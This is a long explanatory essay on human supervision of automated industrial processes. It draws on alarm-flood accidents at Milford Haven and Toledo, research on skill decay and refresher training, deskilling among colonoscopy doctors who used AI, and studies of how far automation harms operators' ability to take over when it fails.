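Ten alarms in ten minutes has become the usual threshold for an alarm flood. This is a convention, and the number a person can handle depends on the plant, the job and the individual. An alarm that needs only an acknowledgement takes seconds, but one that needs a diagnosis can take the whole ten minutes. The rate also doesn't measure whether the alarms are true. The machine in the example above, with an alarm every 16 or 17 minutes, would meet the EEMUA benchmark for steady operation even though 99 in 100 of its alarms were false.

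Averages can hide alarm floods. On one day in 2022, a control console at an Ohio refinery recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. Spread over a 30-day month, those alarms add about five an hour, so a refinery that reports only a monthly average could have a day like that and see little change in its figures.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The disturbance had shut a valve that let liquid out of one of the cracking unit's vessels, and the valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open.

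Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and had no normal way out. The vessel filled and vented into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas and could not handle so much liquid. For several hours the operators tried to steady the unit. Their screens showed parts of the process, but no display let them compare how much material was entering the unit with how much was leaving, a comparison that would have pointed to the blockage.

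In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, find the part of the plant it refers to and decide what to do in that time. A pipe in the flare system then broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Nobody died, and 26 people had minor injuries.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, attributed the accident to several failures besides the alarms. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the misreported valve, poor maintenance of plant and instruments, and a modification the company made without assessing its consequences. The regulator also criticised the lack of process overviews on the screens and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. It judged that the excessive number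 of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but no alarm could have alerted them to the valve, because the control system's information about it was wrong. Most of the alarms signalled effects. To find the cause, the operators had to doubt an indication on their screens, and the hundreds of other signals left them little chance to do so.

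### Toledo, 2022

The Ohio refinery with the 3,712 alarms was the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the events of 20 September 2022 almost minute by minute. The accident killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage, including lost use of the plant.

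The trouble began early that morning in a unit that treats naphtha, a light, flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. A pressure-relief valve opened and closed so violently that it shook the pipework, and at 8:12 a.m. a small pipe broke off. Staff shut the unit down and bypassed a connected gas plant. The tower that distils the crude kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to a storage line, which could not take all of it when the tower was unstable.

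From about 7 a.m. the console covering this part of the refinery was in an alarm flood. Of the 72 ten-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., only two had fewer than 10 alarms. One alarm, for high pressure in the crude tower, stayed active for about eight hours. An alarm that has been active that long gives an operator no new information but still takes up attention. The company's written guidance defined a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but the company had no site-specific guidance on how to manage one.

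In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the crude tower down or recirculating its oil without new feed. They decided to do neither for the time being. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift did not learn of these options. The night shift's coordinator later told investigators that he had never seen the refinery run in that state and had no technical guidance for it.

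Soon after the night shift took over, a board operator (the person at the control console) cut off the light crude oil feeding the tower, because it was producing more naphtha than the plant could send away. A pump on the heavy crude line sped up automatically, which kept the total flow constant while the mixture changed sharply. About 40 minutes later the change reached the tower, the tower heated up, and vapour surged out of its top. The drum that collects the condensed naphtha went from 65 to 89 per cent full in less than two minutes.

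The board operators feared that the drum would overflow into a compressor and shut down another unit. At 5:41 p.m. one of them opened a valve that sent the naphtha to the bypassed gas plant, thinking it could be stored there. They did not know that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of that plant's tower. The tower filled, and the naphtha overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally holds only gas on its way to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

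The high-level alarm for that drum sounded at 6:10 p.m., ranked and coloured as high priority. A board operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, just after a second alarm for a still higher level. In those seven minutes the console received 55 alarms. One board operator described "feeling very overwhelmed" as alarms kept arriving with almost everything in manual control. The workers outside opened valves and removed a flange to drain the drum as fast as they could, and naphtha ran onto the ground. Its vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m.

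The Board found that the direct cause was the release of naphtha to the ground. It named five contributing factors: weak safeguards against overflowing vessels, which left too much to human intervention; the failure to shut down or recirculate; ineffective policies for abnormal situations; the alarm flood; and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. In 2019 naphtha had overflowed into the same drum by the same route, and the company had added no engineered protection against a repeat. The Board concluded that with fewer alarms the night shift "might have" traced the naphtha to the gas plant and closed the valve.

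That cautious wording seems right, because the alarm flood does not explain every decision. The board operators opened the valve at 5:41 in response to a true warning, after looking for somewhere to put the naphtha. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes that decision to a lack of clear instructions and of anywhere else to send the naphtha. The flood probably did most harm afterwards. It contributed to the seven-minute delay, and it made the source of the liquid harder to identify during the 65 minutes between the opening of the valve and the fire. The flood also resulted from running an unstable plant all day. The Board thought that shutting down or recirculating would probably have let operators cope with the alarms, since both would have calmed the process causing them.

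As at Milford Haven, the screens lacked an overview comparing what entered and left each unit. The Board thought such a display could have shown the operators where the overflow came from. It had already recommended one after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Sorting alarms by priority was not enough at Toledo, because the operator still had to find the important alarm among the others.

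The Board also asked the refinery to stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average, and it asked the International Society of Automation to add targets to ISA-18.2 for the number of alarm floods, their length, the alarms in each and the peak rate. The refinery's new owner has since adopted the EEMUA guidance. According to a later status summary from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and keeps a list of consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes so staff can review each case.

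### Faults that sound no alarm

In both refineries, operators received hundreds or thousands of signals about the consequences of a fault but none about an essential part of its cause. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open. At Toledo, nothing drew the night shift's attention to a valve that the day shift had closed, and a flow meter on the storage line had gone beyond its range and displayed a misleading value. During an alarm flood, operators may therefore have to find a problem that no alarm has flagged while dealing with the ones that alarms have flagged.

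Most unflagged exceptions happen on quiet shifts. Sometimes no instrument measures what has gone wrong, as with the leaking yoghurt seam or a film that drifts in a way no tool in the fab checks. Sometimes the instrument or the alarm has failed, and a failed alarm is silent, just as a working one is when the plant is healthy. And sometimes, as Bainbridge noted, the automation hides the fault by compensating for it. If deposits build up in a heater, the controller opens the steam valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays correct until the valve is fully open. A temperature alarm stays silent for weeks, although an alarm on the valve position would have caught the trend.

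Bainbridge concluded from cases like this that automatic controls should monitor the variables they adjust for unusual movement, and that automatic systems "should fail obviously". People tend to get gradually worse under strain, which engineers often count as an advantage over machines that simply stop. Bainbridge advised against copying this in a computer, because gradual failure is harder to catch. Errors in software, including AI systems, are also harder to catch when the output is still plausible.

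In the false-alarm example, an operator also has little reason to doubt the system when no alarm sounds. Of the million cycles, 989,902 set off no alarm, and only one of those contains a fault. No one could justify inspecting nearly a million good items to find it. Checking a random sample would not help much either, because an inspector who examines one in a thousand of these items has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the faulty one.

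Sampling works much better when the fault persists. If a chamber starts depositing film incorrectly and doesn't stop, a fab that measures every 25th wafer will miss at most 24 bad ones before it measures one. The quiet excursions that Shteinberg described would then be short, as long as the fab measures the property that has drifted. The engineer must therefore choose in advance what to measure, and can only plan for faults that somebody has thought of.

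For the rest, detection depends on a person noticing something odd. The experiments on complacency are the nearest laboratory equivalent, because the green light stayed on whenever the software missed a fault. People noticed those misses well when supervision was their only task or when they had reason to doubt the software from its earlier behavior. Operators in a very reliable factory rarely have that reason, and they usually have other work to do.

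## Losing skills that are seldom used

An operator who notices a fault must also know how to respond. Bainbridge thought operators who only watch a process gradually lose that ability, but she had no measurements to show it. Psychologists have since measured how fast people lose many kinds of skill, and one research group has done so with a simulated process plant.

*Skill decay* is the loss of a trained skill, or of knowledge, over a period without use. People can also fail at a rare task because they never acquired the skill. The night shift's coordinator at Toledo, for example, had never seen the refinery run in the state he took over, so he could not have lost the skill of running it that way. People may also know the procedure but be unable to carry it out while alarms are sounding and a manager is standing behind them.

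Supervisors can fail at a task in ways that look the same to an investigator but need different remedies. *Refresher training* (short practice, testing or rehearsal after initial training) can restore a skill that someone once had. Someone who never learned the task needs full training, and someone who can recite the steps but not perform them needs to practise them. Bainbridge worried about later generations of supervisors, who would never have run a plant by hand. Research on skill decay doesn't settle that concern, because those supervisors would not have acquired the skills in the first place.

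"Loss" may be too strong a word for what happens to seldom-used skills. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, draw on the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's theory that a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve as newer learning competes with it. If the theory is right, people should regain a neglected skill much faster than they first learned it. This would help when an operator can try again, but not when the first attempt has to succeed.

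### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. It measured skill loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Immediately after training, *d* was −0.01, or practically no loss. After more than a year without use, it was −1.4. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would then perform worse than about 92 per cent of people did just after training.

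People also kept physical skills better than cognitive ones, and skills scored for speed better than those scored for accuracy. They kept their skill at natural tasks, such as typing or flying on instruments, better than at artificial ones, such as finding a way through a maze. Diagnosing a fault in a plant is cognitive work that has to be accurate, so the skill is at greater risk, although it is also a natural task that people have real reasons to learn.

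According to Arthur and colleagues, earlier experiments were fairly conclusive that, even over months or years, people retain continuous tasks, such as keeping a moving target centred, better than tasks with a fixed series of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found more decay in fixed-step tasks, in more cognitively demanding tasks, and after longer periods of non-use.

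Bainbridge described in most detail the feel for how far to move a control and when. This is a continuous skill and probably lasts fairly well, which complicates her account. The skill of starting up a plant after an overhaul is probably easier to lose, because it is a long series of steps in a set order.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory studies, which supplied 88 per cent of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed. They considered *overlearning*, which is training that continues after a person can do the task, to be probably the most important influence on how much people retain, but people in laboratory studies seldom have years of it.

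*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. After training ended, performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on tasks scored for accuracy, and by 0.06 on tasks scored for speed or a mixture of the two. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

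A loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month adds up to about one standard deviation after a year without use, which is in line with the 1998 figure for more than a year. The rate can't stay constant for long, because people can't lose more than they gained. The analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment, so it is a rough guide at best to how quickly an engineer forgets how to diagnose a fault.

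### How long a crew goes without meeting a fault

These rates matter only if people in factories go many months without using a skill. Suppose a particular fault occurs once a year on average, and five crews take turns running the plant. If the fault is equally likely to happen on any crew's shift, each crew will see it once every five years on average.

The gaps between faults vary a good deal around the five-year average. If faults occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance that a crew meets none in *t* years is e^(−t/5). That is about 55 per cent over three years and 37 per cent over five, so more than a third of the people who have worked in the plant for five years will never have dealt with the fault on shift.

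The table shows the same calculation for more common and less common faults. The last column uses 6.5 months because by then people have lost about half of their gains in accuracy.

| How often the fault occurs in the plant | Average gap for one crew | Chance that a crew has not met it in the last three years | Chance that a crew has not met it in the last 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5 months | under 0.1 per cent | 27 per cent |
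| Once a year | 5 years | 55 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Once in five years | 25 years | 89 per cent | 98 per cent |

When the yearly fault occurs, there is about a 90% chance that the crew on duty last dealt with it more than 6.5 months ago or has never dealt with it. The gap is longer for individuals. If a crew has two console operators and only one of them handles the fault, each operator handles it once every ten years on average.

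Real faults are less evenly spread, which makes the crews' experience more unequal than the table suggests. Faults may cluster after an overhaul or during a storm, so that one crew meets the same fault three times in a week while the other four never see it. Engineers are better placed, at least if all five crews call the same one, because that engineer meets the fault every year. If five engineers share the calls equally, each meets it only once in five years.

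### Starting up a simulated plant

Kluge and her colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum have tested how well people remember a rarely used plant procedure and which kinds of refresher training help. Student volunteers started up a simulated waste-water plant on a computer. The basic procedure has 13 steps. The operator sets the flow through a valve, waits until a tank holds 200 litres, opens the next valve, and later switches on a heater and waits for it to reach 60°C. The operator has to complete the steps in the right order within three minutes, and also has to record the level of another tank every 50 seconds without a reminder.

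The first two studies in *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) compared four kinds of refresher, with 68 people in each study. In one study, people either practised the start-up again or demonstrated it. Both refreshers helped people retain the skill, although demonstrating it imposed a higher mental workload. The other study tried two refreshers that did not involve running the plant. People either took a test of their knowledge of the procedure or did *symbolic rehearsal*, going through the steps without carrying them out. People given either of these refreshers retained their knowledge of the procedure, but their skill at performing it still declined moderately.

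This is direct evidence that someone can know a procedure but no longer perform it well. Operators may therefore pass a plant's written readiness test and still struggle at the console.

Frank and Kluge then ran three more studies with 240 engineering students, 80 in each. In the first study, the students learned the fixed 13 steps. In the second, the steps after the thirteenth depended on the temperature of the heaters. In the third, students had to do a short extra sequence alongside the main one whenever a tank became too full or too empty.

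In two hours of training, the students did four start-ups with the manual and four without it. The researchers excluded the 14 who failed to produce a minimum amount of purified gas, so the experiments measured the loss of a skill rather than a failure to learn it. A week later, a quarter of the students practised four start-ups with the manual. Another quarter took a skill test, a single start-up from memory in which they were to imagine that a small town depended on them for water. Another quarter did symbolic rehearsal, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a list. The rest did nothing. Two weeks after the initial training, everyone started up the plant again without help.

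The table gives the average litres of purified gas the students produced. The first column of figures shows the best training attempt of the students who later had no refresher. The other columns show the first attempt two weeks after training.

| Type of start-up | No refresher, best attempt in training | No refresher, two weeks later | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
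| Fixed steps | 337 | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Steps that depend on temperature | 396 | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

Without a refresher, output fell by 75 to 95 per cent in two weeks. Part of that fall comes from comparing each student's best attempt in training with a single later attempt, which would have lowered the average somewhat even if nobody had forgotten anything. Output is also a harsh measure, because a mistake in one late step can leave a student with no gas at all.

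The number of mistakes is a fairer measure, but the results are still poor. Students without a refresher made 11 to 27 per cent of the possible mistakes in training and 53 to 67 per cent two weeks later. Students who had a refresher made 26 to 35 per cent two weeks later, about half as many.

Frank and Kluge measure the differences between groups with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation between people that the type of refresher accounts for, after allowing for how well they did in training. For output, it was 0.13 with fixed steps, 0.18 when the steps depended on temperature and 0.35 with two sequences at once. Researchers usually call anything above about 0.14 a large effect.

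In the combined results of the three studies, students whose refresher was practice made fewer mistakes than those whose refresher was the skill test, and the skill test was no better than symbolic rehearsal. When the steps depended on temperature, the refreshers as a group gave no significant advantage over no refresher, in either output or mistakes. Students who had only rehearsed that procedure on screen produced almost no gas.

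Frank and Kluge's combined results favour practice, but they suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time and did well when the steps varied. They also warn that a skill test may lead to more start-up mistakes, so a plant where a wrong valve setting is dangerous would have good reason to choose practice. However, only the practice refresher gave students four more start-ups with the manual open. No group had the same extra practice during the first week, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the benefit came from spacing the practice out and how much from having more of it.

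### Performing under pressure

In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) used the same 13-step start-up to test whether pressure makes forgetting worse. They had in mind a plant restart watched by supervisors who want production to resume as soon as possible. Of the 80 engineering students, 76 met the training standard. About half had a refresher after a week, practising four start-ups with the manual.

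Before the final start-up, about half of each group gave a mock job interview and then counted backwards in steps of 17. Two people in white coats watched coldly and gave no feedback, and a camera recorded everything. The other students did similar tasks with no audience or camera. Saliva samples showed that the interview had raised cortisol, a stress hormone.

The refresher mattered far more than the stress. Students who had practised produced 276 litres under stress and 257 without it. Those who had not practised produced 150 and 127 litres, although all four groups had averaged about 350 litres on their last training attempt. The refresher's effect on output had a partial eta squared of 0.25. Stress did not affect output, but it made students forget more of the tank readings, a smaller effect with a partial eta squared of 0.07.

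Stress seems to have harmed performance on the side task but not on the main job. In a real plant, the side task might be the monitoring that reveals a second fault. Practice did not prevent this harm. Among students who had practised, the calm ones recorded every tank reading, while the stressed ones missed about one in five.

The students also took a written test on the procedure, and all four groups scored between 25 and 28 points out of 54. Neither stress nor practice significantly affected their scores, even though students without practice produced about half as much gas as those with it. However, they took the test after five start-ups, which may have reminded them of what they had forgotten.

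The skill also came back quickly over those repeated start-ups. The groups differed on the first two attempts but not on the third, fourth or fifth. This fits the idea that the students had kept the skill but had trouble retrieving it. A few practice runs just before a planned start-up might therefore be enough to restore plant operators' skill, but they would not help with a fault that occurs without warning.

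A mock interview is a mild stress compared with the afternoon at Toledo, and the interview ended before the start-up began. Kluge and colleagues suggest applying the stress during the task in a later study. Until someone does, these results provide little evidence about what an operator can remember during an alarm flood.

### Students and veterans

The experiments probably exaggerate how much skill an experienced refinery operator would lose in two weeks. The students learned a start-up in an afternoon and had to work from memory. An operator with twenty years in the control room has had far more practice at running a plant, understands why one step follows another, and could use that understanding to work out a forgotten step. Operators also normally have the written procedure in front of them.

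Operators in a real plant go much longer than two weeks without practice, though, and long service gives them little practice at rare tasks. In the plant with five crews, an operator with twenty years' service would have met the yearly fault about four times, whereas each student did eight start-ups on the first day. Frank and Kluge acknowledge that their results cover only novices and weeks of non-use, but they argue that time spent on the task matters more than length of service. An experienced operator may therefore be an expert at ordinary shifts but close to a novice at handling the yearly fault.

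*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviews 58 studies of complex cognitive skills, such as diagnosing faults and controlling processes. It similarly concludes that experience slows decay but cannot prevent it completely. In one study, people lost the most on a simple, standard skill, even though they had the most experience with it and had practised it as a refresher, and nobody could explain why. The review describes the range of the research but doesn't calculate an average effect. It also comes from the same university department as the start-up experiments, so it is not a fully independent check on them.

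The review found that even brief refreshers help, but that practising set procedures does not necessarily prepare people for new situations. People who had learned how the parts of a system affect one another did better in those situations. Crews can lose their ability to coordinate, in addition to the skills each member forgets. The review found no studies of refresher training for teams on complex cognitive tasks.

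The best evidence against rapid decay comes from *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000), which reports an experiment with a much longer gap. In it, 25 people trained for about six hours on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within limits, and people had to step in when something failed. Eight months later, 17 of the 25 returned for another session without having practised in between.

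The participants did better than in the first session, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. Conditions in the cabin were out of limits for 3.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the hardest faults. On the faults they had practised in training, they did worse, but the time out of limits rose only from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

Several features of the experiment helped people do well. The researchers took their first measurement in the first hour of a three-hour session, so participants had two more hours of practice before the eight-month gap. Participants could consult a guide to the faults, as real operators can consult a procedure, and most of the work was continuous control, which people retain better than a series of steps. With 17 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate loss of skill. It is still good evidence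 that an eight-month gap need not destroy a person's ability to control a process when written guidance is available.

The way people had learned the task affected how quickly they diagnosed faults. Some had learned to follow set procedures, and others had learned how the parts of the system interact. Before the gap, the procedure group took 92 seconds on average to identify a fault and the other group took 109. Eight months later, the procedure group took 131 seconds and the other group took 113. Understanding the system seems to have preserved people's speed, but the groups had only ten and seven people, so the study needs repeating.

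Studies in industry are rarer. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, including Kluge, 2025) reports on two short refreshers for people in the chemical industry. In one study, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised for emergencies in virtual reality and were assessed three times. The training led to fewer errors, better performance in emergency scenarios and faster responses. In the other, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions about teamwork on the job. Afterwards they were more aware of the teamwork behaviours covered and showed more of them.

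These studies suggest that short refreshers are practical in a working plant. The chemical industry, unlike aviation and shipping, has no common standard for them. The studies do not resolve the objection about veterans. The technicians in the virtual-reality study were still in training, and the teamwork study measured how people behave with each other rather than whether they can operate a plant. A before-and-after comparison can also show an improvement because people know what the assessors are looking for the second time.

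Researchers could test skill loss directly by finding out when operators who learned a procedure years ago last carried it out, then having them do it in a simulator without warning. Firms that already own a training simulator could do this cheaply.

### Doctors who worked with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well experienced doctors perform when they go back to working without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can point out suspicious areas, and numerous trials have shown that doctors find more adenomas with its help.

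The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four medical centres in Poland. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 from before the centres adopted the software and 648 from afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of about 145.

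The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true drop could be small. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced.

The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so other things may have changed at the same time. The later patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex do not capture. If doctors tended to use the software on patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. A heavier workload could also have lowered the detection rate. According to a press release on Scimex, a science news site, the researchers acknowledged the limits of an observational study and called for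 more research. The study also involved only one AI system and only highly experienced doctors, so it can't show whether beginners would lose more or less skill.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They were still doing colonoscopies and regularly saw adenomas, which are common. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to software that pointed things out. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had worked with consistently reliable software also kept missing more faults after the researchers switched it off, although they had little time to forget how to read a gauge.

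Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking doctors to find every adenoma in recorded examinations, with no other task to do. Doctors who found fewer than before would have lost some of the skill itself, while those who found as many would have kept the skill but changed how they use it.

A factory that introduces AI inspection cannot tell whether its inspectors' skills have declined unless it measured them beforehand. It could record how many defects they find unaided in a set of parts before it installs the software, then repeat the test on the same parts every few months. If only some inspectors use the software at first, the rest provide the comparison group that the Polish study lacked.

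## Taking over from the automation when it fails

An operator can notice a fault, know the remedy and still take over badly, because the right action depends on what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator responding to an alarm has to find this out while the fault develops. Most laboratory evidence suggests that automation makes this harder, and that it gets harder the more the automation does, but researchers disagree sharply about whether these findings apply to real control rooms.

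### Losing the picture

*Situation awareness* means knowing the current state of a process, what it means and what will happen next. In the case of the fouled heater, an operator would see that the steam valve is 90 per cent open, realise that deposits must be building up, and work out that the valve will be fully open by the weekend. The operator could do the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

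A person is *out of the loop* when they have not been controlling the process and so lack situation awareness when called to act. Slides from SA Technologies, the firm of the engineer Mica Endsley, who developed much of this research, divide the problem into detecting that something has failed and then understanding what state the system is in. The operator needs to understand the automation as well as the process. One of the slides' examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation was following their instructions, but they did not realize what they had told it to do.

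The best-known experiment is by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The researchers varied how much control the students kept, then made the system fail so that they had to decide alone. Students with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought students most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it.

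That explanation fits the design of the experiment. One session is too short for students to forget how to do a task, so skill decay cannot account for the delay. Complacency is also an unlikely cause, because the students had only one task, and Parasuraman and colleagues had found little complacency under that condition. A person may therefore watch carefully and still understand the situation less well than someone who is making the decisions. This resembles the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

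The harm in this experiment, however, was slower decisions, which matter a great deal in a cockpit but perhaps very little in a plant where the process can safely run for another ten minutes.

### Degrees of automation

Designers usually have options between full automation and none. Researchers usually divide the work into four stages: sensing, analysing, deciding and acting. The *degree of automation* is how much of this work the automation does. In a semiconductor plant, a machine that measures the film on each wafer automates the sensing. Software that compares the readings with earlier lots and identifies a probable cause automates the analysis. If it also recommends a new heater setting, it automates part of the decision, and if it enters the setting itself, it automates the action.

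Each stage can also be automated to a higher or lower level. At the deciding stage, software may offer the engineer several remedies, choose one and carry it out unless the engineer objects, or choose one without asking. A system counts as more automated if it automates a stage to a higher level, automates a later stage, or both. These rules can't rank every pair of systems, such as software that diagnoses faults completely but leaves the remedy to the engineer and software that diagnoses poorly but selects a remedy.

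Researchers study how the degree of automation affects a takeover by measuring *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation has failed. Some hoped that a middle degree of automation would let the machine do much of the work while keeping the person involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, explored this idea with a task in which people had to keep up with a changing situation. The results differed somewhat from those of the 1995 experiment. Situation awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation, but return-to-manual performance showed almost no relation to it.

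### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens and colleagues named the pattern they expected across such experiments the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They attribute the worse performance to people losing situation awareness as the automation takes over more of the task.

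Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors*. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with working by hand at the bottom, and then ranked them again by how well people did. Two conditions tied in the performance ranking unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

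*Kendall's tau* measures how far two such rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of conditions and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs).

A tau of 1 means that performance rose with every step of automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no overall tendency. When conditions tie, a common version of the formula divides by less than the total number of pairs. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and the most automated one performs significantly better than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. The more automated system does better in two of the three pairs and the third pair is tied, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

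The table shows the average tau across experiments, and how many experiments pointed each way.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with more automation | Little or no relation | Fell with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
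| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well supported. The harm after it fails is less consistent, since only five of nine experiments found it. The p-value was 0.031 for return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for situation awareness, but both come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double these values, putting both above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence on workload is weaker than reported. The published p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic printed beside it, −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11.

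Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which takeover became one second slower can have the same tau as one in which people lost control completely, if both differences were significant. Differences that were not significant became ties, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counted as evidence of no effect. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that this may have led them to underestimate the trends.

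### Where the harm seems to begin

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Practice time, expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display made no clear difference, although a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed with so few experiments. The only condition that stood out was whether the automation selected an action or only analysed the situation. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance.

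If that is right, an engineer whose software measures the film and suggests a cause stays reasonably well prepared to act without it, but is much less prepared if the software also chooses the remedy. Like Endsley and Kiris, Onnasch and colleagues explained this by arguing that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation.

The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin research group to which two of the meta-analysis's authors belonged. The idea is plausible and the two results agree, but two experiments from one group can't establish where a boundary lies.

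Onnasch and colleagues also found that each added degree of automation seemed to bring some extra risk when people had to take over, so they rejected the idea that a medium degree is best. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of these experiments used students who had learned a simple task in a few hours. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would hold for professionals. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. One of the four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used a task from an imagined future.

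The meta-analysis's four experiments with professionals had mixed results. With more automation, commercial pilots in a full simulator did better in routine work, and military personnel working outside their expertise did worse. The other two experiments found no relation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested how professionals take over from the automation, and it found no significant effect on return-to-manual performance.

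Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence came from simulators at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, and at the French electricity company EDF. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed four of their studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the crews had to help when systems failed. The researchers expected crews who were new to so much automation to fall out of the loop. Using performance scores, video, interviews and a process expert's judgement, they found 17 probable cases, but after closer analysis they concluded that the expected drops in performance were absent.

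Another study, at EDF, tested automated operating procedures, in which a computer does some of the steps that operators normally read from a manual. Participants did routine work more efficiently with the automation. The degree of automation had no effect on how they handled failures, on situation awareness or on workload. But they were mostly engineers, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they could ignore the procedure system.

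The main test was a second experiment on automated procedures. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) compared the results directly with the predictions of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Each crew did four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation.

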